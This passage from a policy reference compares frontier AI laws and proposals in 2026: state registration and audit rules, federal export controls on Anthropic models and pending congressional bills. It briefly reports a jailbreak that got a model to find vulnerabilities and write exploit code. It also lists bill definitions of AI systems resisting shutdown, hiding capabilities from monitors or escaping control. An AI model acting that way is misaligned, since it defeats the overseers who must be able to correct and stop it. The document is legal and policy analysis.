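One provision of the amended law resembles a license requirement. In the text published by the New York State Senate, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file with DIGIT and has paid its share of the office's costs. "Develop" presumably includes training, so a large developer that trains or even just operates a frontier model in New York without filing breaks the law. SB 53 has no such rule.

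The statement must give the company's names and addresses, its major owners and three people whom officials can contact. For a privately held company, the major owners are those who own at least 5% or have done so in the past five years. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if it transfers ownership of the model or the information changes materially. The statutory list does not include the models a company is training, how much compute they use or how they performed in tests, but DIGIT may ask for more information.

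The statute gives DIGIT no power to refuse a statement and no procedure for rejecting one. It sets no test for the developer to pass and no period for officials to review the filing. The developer satisfies the rule by filing and paying, and may carry on even if DIGIT never replies. Registration is therefore a form of notification by the test set out at the start of this reference, even though operating without it is unlawful.

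Two complications do not change this. DIGIT prescribes the form, so it might treat a blank or false statement as no statement at all, but the company could fix that by filling in the form correctly. The department also calculates each company's share of the costs, so in theory a developer could be left waiting for a bill, though it would be odd to penalize a company for not paying before it was billed.

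Registration also happens too rarely to work as a check on training. If a company files in January 2027 and its details stay the same, it could begin several training runs before its January 2029 renewal without telling New York about any of them.

After notice and a hearing, a company that doesn't file, or files false information, faces a fine of $1,000 a day, plus whatever it owes toward the office's costs. A year's delay would cost $365,000, which is less than 0.1% of the lowest revenue at which the duty applies. The Attorney General could arguably seek the larger fines as well, since the statement is a document the law requires a developer to send. The state opened an online registration portal in autumn 2026 and told companies to register by 1 January. A spokesperson declined to give details of how the state would act against those that did not, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE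 Act* (2026).

Gounardes has since tried to restore a limit on risk. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S10456* (2026), which he introduced in May, would require DIGIT to adopt minimum standards for developers' frameworks by 1 July 2028, "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". DIGIT would then define the limit, which the deleted ban had left to the courts, and this would partly address Hochul's complaint about specificity. Developers could still train or deploy a model without DIGIT approving their frameworks first. The bill went to the Senate's technology committee. Hochul said in September that she was looking for ways to build on the RAISE Act.

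### Illinois SB 315 and the yearly audit

The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) became law in Illinois on 6 July 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) classes it as a broadly bipartisan bill. From 1 January 2027, it will require much the same as the other two states' laws: a published framework, transparency reports and reports of critical safety incidents. Incident reports are due within 72 hours. Developers must also register with state regulators, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), but registration is not known to require a regulator's consent.

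The law also protects whistleblowers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents these protections as stronger than California's, but California already requires the internal reporting channel and regular updates that the firm cites. The actual addition seems to be employees' access to the Attorney General's hotline for workplace rights.

Illinois differs in requiring an audit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. If a company with a frontier model first passes $500 million in revenue in 2028, it would qualify on 1 January 2029, and its audit duty would begin that April.

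Auditors check whether the developer complies with the law's requirements for frameworks, according to Wilson Sonsini. In practice this should mean checking that the framework covers everything the law requires and that the company follows it. If a company has promised to test before release whether each model can help with biological weapons, the auditor can ask for the test records. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended.

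Illinois auditors mainly check whether a company has kept promises that it wrote itself. A company that kept every promise in a weak framework could therefore get a clean report, whether or not its model was safe. The audit in the first print of New York's bill would have gone further, because it would have checked compliance with a ban on deployment at unreasonable risk, which the Illinois law lacks.

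The Illinois law requires auditors to be competent and independent and to have access to all the materials they need, though DLA Piper (2026) notes that they must follow the developer's rules on security and confidentiality. According to Carahsoft's *SLED Policy IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a leaflet from a company that sells technology to governments, an auditor may have no financial interest in the developer. But the developer still hires the auditor, so the "soft pressure" that a METR employee described to California's senators could arise in Illinois too.

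### What follows a bad audit

Suppose an auditor finds in 2028 that a company released a model without a test it had promised in its framework. According to Carahsoft, the company must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and send the results to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The model stays on the market in the meantime. The Attorney General can sue, and Carahsoft puts the maximum fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

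No known provision of SB 315 makes a clean audit a condition of training, using or releasing a model, or lets an official suspend a model because of a bad audit. Audits are yearly, but developers release models more often, so an auditor will often be examining decisions about models that customers have been using for months. A California committee briefly added a requirement to SB 1047 for an auditor's certificate before a model's use or release, but Illinois did not adopt anything similar.

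A bad audit report can still harm the company. It gives the Attorney General evidence that would otherwise take subpoenas, and customers, investors and insurers learn that an outsider found the company breaking its commitments. A company preparing for an audit may find problems and fix them first, but, as under SB 53, it also has a reason to keep its commitments vague.

Illinois will need enough qualified auditors by 2028. The two laws that California passed in September 2026 should help supply them, and Virginia has told its officials to study a similar system. Congress could make the Illinois audit redundant. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the state must designate any federal rules on audits, incident reports or risk mitigation that are at least substantially equivalent to its own, and complying with those rules can then count as complying with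 the state's.

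## United States federal review of new models in 2026

The federal government intervened in the release of several frontier models in 2026, although Congress had passed no law specifically for such models. It relied on an executive order and a 2018 export-control statute that officials had never before applied to the use of an AI model.

### The reporting rule of 2023

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, had dealt with training itself. It told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, the most powerful models. A company had to describe its planned and ongoing training, how it protected the model's parameters from theft, and the results of its safety tests. Until the department wrote its own definition of the models covered, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than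 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

The order required notification but gave the department no power to refuse a training run. In September 2024 the department proposed a regulation requiring quarterly reports on training, including runs planned for the next six months. It had not finished the regulation when President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025.

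After that, federal testing depended on agreements with the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the government's standards agency access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for publishing test results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Executive Order 14409

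The administration's approach changed after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. Officials drafted an order that reportedly asked developers to share such models with the government up to 90 days before release. They pulled the draft on 21 May, after Trump reportedly raised concerns that it would hinder American companies competing with Chinese ones (Arnold & Porter, *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight*, 2026). On 2 June he signed a version that cut the period to 30 days.

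Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is developing is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will receive it early.

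The 30 days come before release to those partners, not to the public. A developer that hands over a model on 1 March could give it to a bank or a power company on 31 March, and to everyone else whenever it chose. The order sets no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered. The order concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen might fall outside it.

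Because the order relies on tests of a model that already exists in some version, it takes effect later than a compute threshold can.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. But the clause does not forbid licensing under another law, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers.

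The order sets no penalty for staying out of the framework. The law firm Arnold & Porter pointed out that the order mentions no formal or informal consequences, and that this leaves agencies room to develop incentives. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part.

### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners working on cyber defense. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed the government about the launch several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Another person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved Fable's release (Freifeld and Shepardson, *US saw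 risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Officials spent hours the next morning trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. David Sacks, an adviser to the White House on AI, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to Fortune (2026). But a source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat.

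At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a license before exporting either model or giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failing to comply, Freifeld and Shepardson reported.

An export license is permission in the strict sense, because Anthropic could not lawfully give a foreign customer access if the Commerce Department never answered its application. The letter did not prohibit access by Americans, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone that night.

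Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell a company that certain exports need a license. The department has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

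Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal powers that the letter cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows the department to require a license when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

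Mayer Brown, another law firm, raised several doubts about this authority. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the software or its source code, was not an export. Almost all of Anthropic's customers use its models that way. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought the department lacked it. The military intelligence rule applies to particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners everywhere. The firm nevertheless thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government's concern a factual basis.

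An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the letter set aside. The case was still pending when the government lifted the controls, so no court had decided whether the department had the authority it claimed.

The public evidence about the jailbreak mostly supports Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it also shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

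Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that, besides the jailbreak, officials worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China. That concern fits the letter's legal basis better than a jailbreak that weaker models could match. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He added that the letter had not had an interagency review and had not needed one, S&P Global (2026) reported.

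On 26 June, Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. On 30 June, he withdrew the license requirement for both models, and Fable became available again the next day. Anthropic had trained an additional filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter also blocked more harmless coding requests.

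*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that, as a condition of the withdrawal, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. The Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

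### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

While the Fable controls were still in force, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners at first. The government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved it.

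OpenAI agreed and began the limited release on 26 June. It described the first users as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Sharing names is notification, but Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported that the government had to clear customers before they could use the model, which would amount to permission for each customer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was not the company's preferred long-term approach to releases.

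On 7 July, after tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for a wide launch. A White House official disputed this in a statement quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July.

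Officials did not treat every capable model this way. On 22 June, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a cybersecurity model that rivaled Mythos, with far less political resistance, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). Without published criteria, a developer could not easily predict which release would lead federal officials to contact it.

### An unpublished framework and a voluntary accord

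Executive Order 14409 required the voluntary framework to be ready by 1 August. The administration reportedly finished it early that month but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Outsiders therefore cannot check how the government selects models, what it asks of developers, or whether a developer loses anything by staying out.

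On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for each company to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". A signatory that dismissed its auditor would face embarrassment, whereas the Illinois audit law would let the state's Attorney General sue. On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

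### Licensing without a statute?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued in August that the administration had created a licensing system in practice. It said the government was now deciding what standards the most capable models had to meet, who could use them early and when everyone else could, though it accepted that no single step amounted to licensing. It also argued that the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer, so participation was voluntary "in name only".

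People close to the events made similar claims. One told Axios, "Companies will not screw with the White House," and called the arrangement a "de-facto licensing regime". An administration official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration.

The White House bases its answer on the text of the order, which describes a voluntary framework and disclaims any licensing requirement in section 3(c). By this account, a company that meets officials or lets them test a model does so by choice. The administration can also point out that it used export controls only after Anthropic had declined to act. IAPP reported that a senior official told Politico the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

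Much of this disagreement is about two separate questions, what the law required and how much pressure companies faced. Asking what a developer could lawfully have refused at each step helps separate them.

| What the government sought | Could the developer lawfully refuse? | What refusal risked |
|---|---|---|
| Early access to a model under Executive Order 14409 | Yes | No penalty in the order |
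| Withdrawal of Fable 5, requested before the letter | Yes | Export controls, which followed within hours |
| A license for foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No, unless a court set the letter aside | Criminal and civil penalties |
| A limited launch of GPT-5.6 | Yes | Possibly a letter like Anthropic's |
| Anthropic's continued cooperation after 30 June | Probably | A renewed license requirement |

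The White House was right that OpenAI did not need permission on 7 July, because no known order had prevented the company from launching GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Anthropic did need permission between 12 and 30 June, but only to give foreign nationals access to Fable or Mythos, which was unlawful under the letter without a license.

The critics were right that refusal had become risky. OpenAI received its request while Anthropic's best public model was still offline because of the government's letter. In July, when a congressman asked Kessler what would make the next developer come forward, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", S&P Global reported. A company would have to consider that remark before declining an invitation to the voluntary framework.

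In 2026 a release was lawful unless the Commerce Department acted against a particular model, so "licensing" does not quite describe the whole arrangement. Officials were using a suspension power whose legal basis looked weak, and companies changed their plans to avoid provoking its use. A company prepared to go to court could have challenged that power, an option it would lack under a valid licensing statute. For a company that cannot withstand two weeks offline, however, the result may be the same as under licensing.

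The arrangement also lacks protections that a statute could provide. The European Commission restricts models under a published law that defines the grounds for doing so, whereas Anthropic received a private letter that, by its account, gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic had consulted the government before launch and still lost access to its market three days later. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected that the administration was increasingly making policy through private letters instead of open rules that apply equally to all.

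Secrecy also makes it hard to rule out favoritism. Anthropic had fallen out with the administration earlier in the year after refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Just Security noted that this dispute led some observers to suspect the government had singled the company out. The suspicion is unproven, and the restrictions on GPT-5.6 are somewhat weak evidence against it, because that model's developer, a rival of Anthropic, was on better terms with the White House.

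Both Anthropic and the Center for American Progress supported some government power over releases. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress wanted Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Members of Congress have since introduced bills that would make some form of review mandatory.

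### What the controls meant for training

None of these federal actions required a company to get consent before training a model. The letter to Anthropic concerned exports and access to two existing models, and the request to OpenAI concerned the launch of a third. While customers could not use Fable, Anthropic could lawfully have begun training its successor. Executive Order 14409 lets developers consult the government about models under development, but they may train without doing so.

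The letter restricted some internal use because it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. For two weeks, an engineer from Canada or India needed a license to use Mythos 5 at the company's own offices, while an American colleague did not. Mayer Brown warned that, on a broad reading of the letter's reasoning, foreign staff who develop or maintain AI infrastructure could also need licenses. That reading could limit who works on a training run, but it would not give the Commerce Department a general power to decide whether the run takes place.

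## Proposals that would require permission

Researchers have designed systems in which a company could not begin a large training run until a regulator approved it. No bill known to be before Congress at the start of December 2026 would require such approval. The main bills would have models reviewed before release, or let officials halt a model in an emergency.

### Academic designs that reach training

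In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues suggested licensing as one way to make developers follow safety standards. Their main alternative was a supervisory authority that could identify and punish violations. They raised the possibility of "licensing the deployment and potentially the development of frontier AI", so they were more tentative about licensing development than deployment.

The paper proposed standards that a licensing authority could use to decide whether a developer had done enough to release a model. Before release, the developer would test the model for dangerous capabilities, check whether people could control it, let outside experts examine it, and choose safeguards to match the risk. The paper listed risk assessment before training separately, among stricter practices that it called "nascent" and in need of further development. Unlike a license to release a model, which could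 have relied on tests of that model, a license to train one would have relied on methods that barely existed in 2023.

A year later, *Certified Safe* set out a full procedure that drew on the Federal Aviation Administration's process for certifying a new type of aircraft. The procedure would apply to any model whose planned training compute exceeded a high threshold.

| Stage | What the company provides | What the regulator decides |
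|---|---|---|
| Before training | Details of the model, a timetable, estimates of how its capabilities will progress, and proof of agreed safety and security measures | Whether to grant a "Training Authorization" |
| During training | A plan of experiments to show that the model meets each requirement for release | What those requirements are |
| After training | The results of the experiments | Whether the model meets the requirements, and on what conditions the company may release it |
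| After release | Continued safety and security measures | Whether the company is keeping to the conditions |

The proposal would require permission both before training and before release. A company that applied and heard nothing could not start training. If it was authorized to train but the regulator never ruled on the finished model, it could not release the model. Settling the release requirements during training would somewhat reduce this second risk, because the company would know what it had to prove before it had finished paying for the model.

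The proposal did not claim that governments could adopt this system immediately. It called for urgent work on better tests, on what a model must demonstrate before release, and on ways to track and detect large uses of compute. It also suggested estimating models' capabilities at checkpoints during training, to learn how predictably they improve. If they improved unpredictably, the capability estimates in an application to train a model would be much less useful.

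In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes introducing an approval requirement in steps. Companies would first notify the government of planned frontier training runs. As models became more capable, regulators could require a risk assessment before each run. The company might submit a "safety case", a structured argument like those required for nuclear power plants, with evidence of the model's expected capabilities and risks, details of information security, and testing plans. Independent assessors could comment on it.

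Developers could eventually need the regulator's approval for particular training runs, as is already required for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. If the regulator was not satisfied that the risks were low enough, the run should not go ahead. Belfield also envisages a later decision on release, based on independent tests, when the regulator could demand more testing or stronger safeguards.

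Belfield would enforce these rules by controlling access to advanced chips. Governments could bar a company that refused oversight from accumulating enough chips for a frontier run. To find secret runs, an auditor could send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data center. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was computing. The scheme assumes that progress will keep depending on huge concentrations of chips, and Belfield accepts that the case for it would be much weaker if developers no longer needed them.

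He argues that the burden on companies would be small because they already assess risks when they plan a training run. That is a good argument for requiring them to share the assessment, but a weaker one for requiring approval, since a company waiting for an answer might have to leave thousands of expensive chips idle.

### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

On 7 September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short outline for an American AI law. They proposed an independent oversight body that would license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models. The license conditions would include risk management and testing before deployment.

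The outline's license applied to companies that develop models, and development could include training. But the outline was not a bill, and it is not known to have specified whether a company would need the license before its first training run or a new approval for each run. It is therefore a proposal for permission, but it does not clearly support requiring approval for individual runs.

In 2025 the two senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The U.S. Senate text would bar anyone from deploying an advanced AI system without meeting the bill's duties for developers under a new Department of Energy evaluation program. Those duties include providing detailed information about the system's training and design. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

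This ban depends on whether the developer has cooperated. The clause does not mention the department's approval of the model, so a developer that met all its duties could apparently release a model that officials disliked.

### The American AI Security Act: 30 days, then 30 more

The American AI Security Act would make the voluntary federal review of new models mandatory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, a developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, and information about its training, safety tests and planned release, before first releasing it and again before deploying a substantially modified version.

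The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. That is wider than the review under Trump's executive order, which concerns only cyber capabilities. The Commerce Department would write the detailed regulations.

Each review would take 30 days, and the government could extend it once by another 30, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. For a model submitted on 1 March, the extended deadline would be 30 April. If the NSA recommended changes by then, the developer would generally have to make them before releasing the model. If the NSA had not finished its review by then, the developer could release the model anyway.

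The bill therefore combines permission with a waiting period. An answer that arrives before the period ends can bind the developer, and a recommendation the developer could not carry out would amount to a refusal. If no answer arrives by then, the developer is treated as having consent.

American drug law once had a similar limit. *Certified Safe* recounts that a 1938 statute gave the FDA 60 days to block an unsafe drug, and that Congress raised this to 180 days in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. Sixty days may also be too short for an AI model whose dangerous capabilities are hard to find.

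Gottheimer said in November that outside testing organizations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. His bill would not require that review before training, so a company could build a model and discover what it could do before the NSA saw it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act: shutdown after an incident

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July. The bill deals with models already in use. It covers a system if developing it took more than $100 million of computing, valued at cloud prices, and if the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

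The Department of Homeland Security would require these companies to maintain the ability to stop a system from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or shut it down altogether. It could order them to use that ability only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four:

- a system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- unintended conduct by a system kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage
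- a system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a system escapes control, which includes changing its own safety restrictions or obtaining its own parameters without authorization

The response must be proportionate, so the department might order a slowdown rather than a shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day.

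A company may run its system without asking permission until the department issues an order. The company then has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and must obey the order in the meantime. If the department does not answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

The bill would do little about training. The orders it lists concern running and using a system, and it covers a company only if the company offers the system to outsiders. Incidents during structured testing do not count. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have covered it. The article calls this "the breach behind the bill", but the sponsors' draft is dated 13 July, before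 the breach became public, which may help explain why the bill fits it poorly.

### The FRONTIER Act: an order that can stop development

Of the main 2026 bills, only the FRONTIER Act expressly lets an official suspend a model's development. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) led the bill, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party.

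The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) largely resembles the state laws and would require published frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and yearly audits. It differs in whom it covers, defining a "large" developer as one that, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. That would include some heavily funded startups that fall below California's revenue threshold. The Commerce Department would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, whereas California leaves their content to the companies.

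The bill also has a registration rule like New York's, but its fine of $10,000 a day is ten times as high. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. Officials cannot refuse the statement, so the rule is not a licensing requirement.

The bill does require licenses for outside assessors. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed assessor to monitor it continuously. At least every six months, the assessor would report on whether the company's precautions kept catastrophic risk acceptable. The bill defines a risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. This review goes further than the Illinois audit, which mainly checks whether a company has kept its own promises.

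After a critical report, the developer has 14 days to tell the assessor what it has done or plans to do, and the assessor has seven days to judge whether that is enough. The developer can keep training and selling models during this process. The bill does not require a favorable assessment for either, though Commerce could write rules on when a developer must correct a problem. An assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

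The Secretary can then suspend or restrict a model's development, internal use or deployment if there is a present or impending catastrophic risk, a term the bill defines much as California's SB 53 does. A provisional order comes first and requires only a preliminary determination. The Secretary may skip advance notice if the danger is too urgent. A final order requires a written finding with its factual basis.

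Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March, and the developer asks for a hearing on 11 March, the last day it can. The Secretary has until 10 April to hold the hearing and decide, and must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order issued on 12 April would last until 11 July, and the Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding for each renewal. If the Secretary does not decide after the hearing, no final order can follow and the provisional order lapses on 15 April, so inaction favors the developer even after the government has intervened.

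Except on constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final one existed, so a developer could lose 45 days of sales to an order that no judge had examined. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

An order from the Secretary can suspend a model's development. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's output, so a company could not avoid it by using the old model to train a replacement.

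The power is poorly suited to the early part of a training run. Like SB 53, the bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and its definition of the broader class refers to models "made available or used" in commerce. A model one week into training may not meet either definition. The Secretary would also struggle to show an impending catastrophe from a training plan alone. The power seems more likely to stop further work on a nearly finished model than to prevent a run from starting.

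The bill would also limit federal power. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), these orders would be "the exclusive means" for any federal actor to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The limit might not have prevented the June letter to Anthropic, since Commerce relied partly on the danger that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. Officials could try to avoid the bill's procedure by citing a different danger.

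Trahan released an outline of a revised bill on 19 November. The bill would let stricter state laws stand, but its full text had not appeared by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build AI. None of the reported changes would require a company to get approval before training.

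### Anthropic's draft: a judge decides

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill among members of Congress, Reuters reported on 16 October, citing Politico. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls.

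Independent evaluators registered with Commerce would periodically examine the companies and their models. The companies could pay the evaluators, but the payment could not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to report it within 72 hours of completing its assessment.

The harm thresholds in Anthropic's draft closely match the FRONTIER Act's, but the draft would require the government to convince a judge before stopping a model. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary stop a model at once, and the developer would have to wait for a final order before challenging the decision in court. Requiring a judge's approval first protects developers better against a mistaken or politically motivated order, but could delay action in a real emergency.

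Anthropic has an obvious interest in this safeguard because it took two models offline in June in response to a letter that no court had reviewed. Its draft would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. The company told Reuters that the government would be able to "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models". Neither that statement nor the reported terms include a requirement for approval before training.

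### Where the proposals would intervene

The table sorts the proposals by stage and by the effect of official silence.

| Proposal | Stage at which it applies | If the authority never acts |
|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | Training, then release | The company may do neither |
| Belfield, final form | Training, then release | The company may do neither |
| Anderljung and colleagues | Release, and possibly development | The company may not do whatever needs a license |
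| Blumenthal-Hawley framework | The company's work on advanced models | No license, though its effect on training is unclear |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Release | Release appears lawful if the developer has met its duties |
| American AI Security Act | Release and major modifications | Release is lawful after 30 days, or 60 with an extension |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Use, after an incident | Use continues |
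| FRONTIER Act | Development, internal use or release, in an emergency | All three continue, and any existing order lapses |
| Anthropic's draft | Mainly release and use, in an emergency | Both continue |

The 2026 proposals mostly concern release and emergency suspension. Only the academic designs would clearly make a company wait for an official's approval before training. Among the 2026 bills, the American AI Security Act comes closest to requiring permission, but it concerns release, and its restriction would lapse if the government missed its deadline. The FRONTIER Act would apply earlier, during development, but the government would have to find the danger and act.

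### After the November elections

None of the bills had become law by the start of December. Any that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

The next Congress will have different leaders. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They also cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers had strongly influenced their choice. Incoming House committee leaders were already lobbying against a special panel on AI that might reduce their authority. More than two dozen House members from both parties had joined a new caucus to help write AI bills.

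Lieu had the most immediate plans. He wanted Congress to pass his bill before January, though it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November, so he will be part of the leadership that sets the House's agenda. Broadband Breakfast reported that he was drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure.

Gottheimer's bill had gone to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee three weeks earlier. Trahan was considering moving her revised FRONTIER Act forward without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Anthropic's draft has no known sponsor.

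## One training run and one security breach under each law

Consider an American laboratory with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and customers in Europe, California, New York and Illinois. It plans a model with 10^12 parameters and will train it on 8 × 10^13 tokens. The usual formula gives the size of the run:

training compute ≈ 6 × 10^12 × (8 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP

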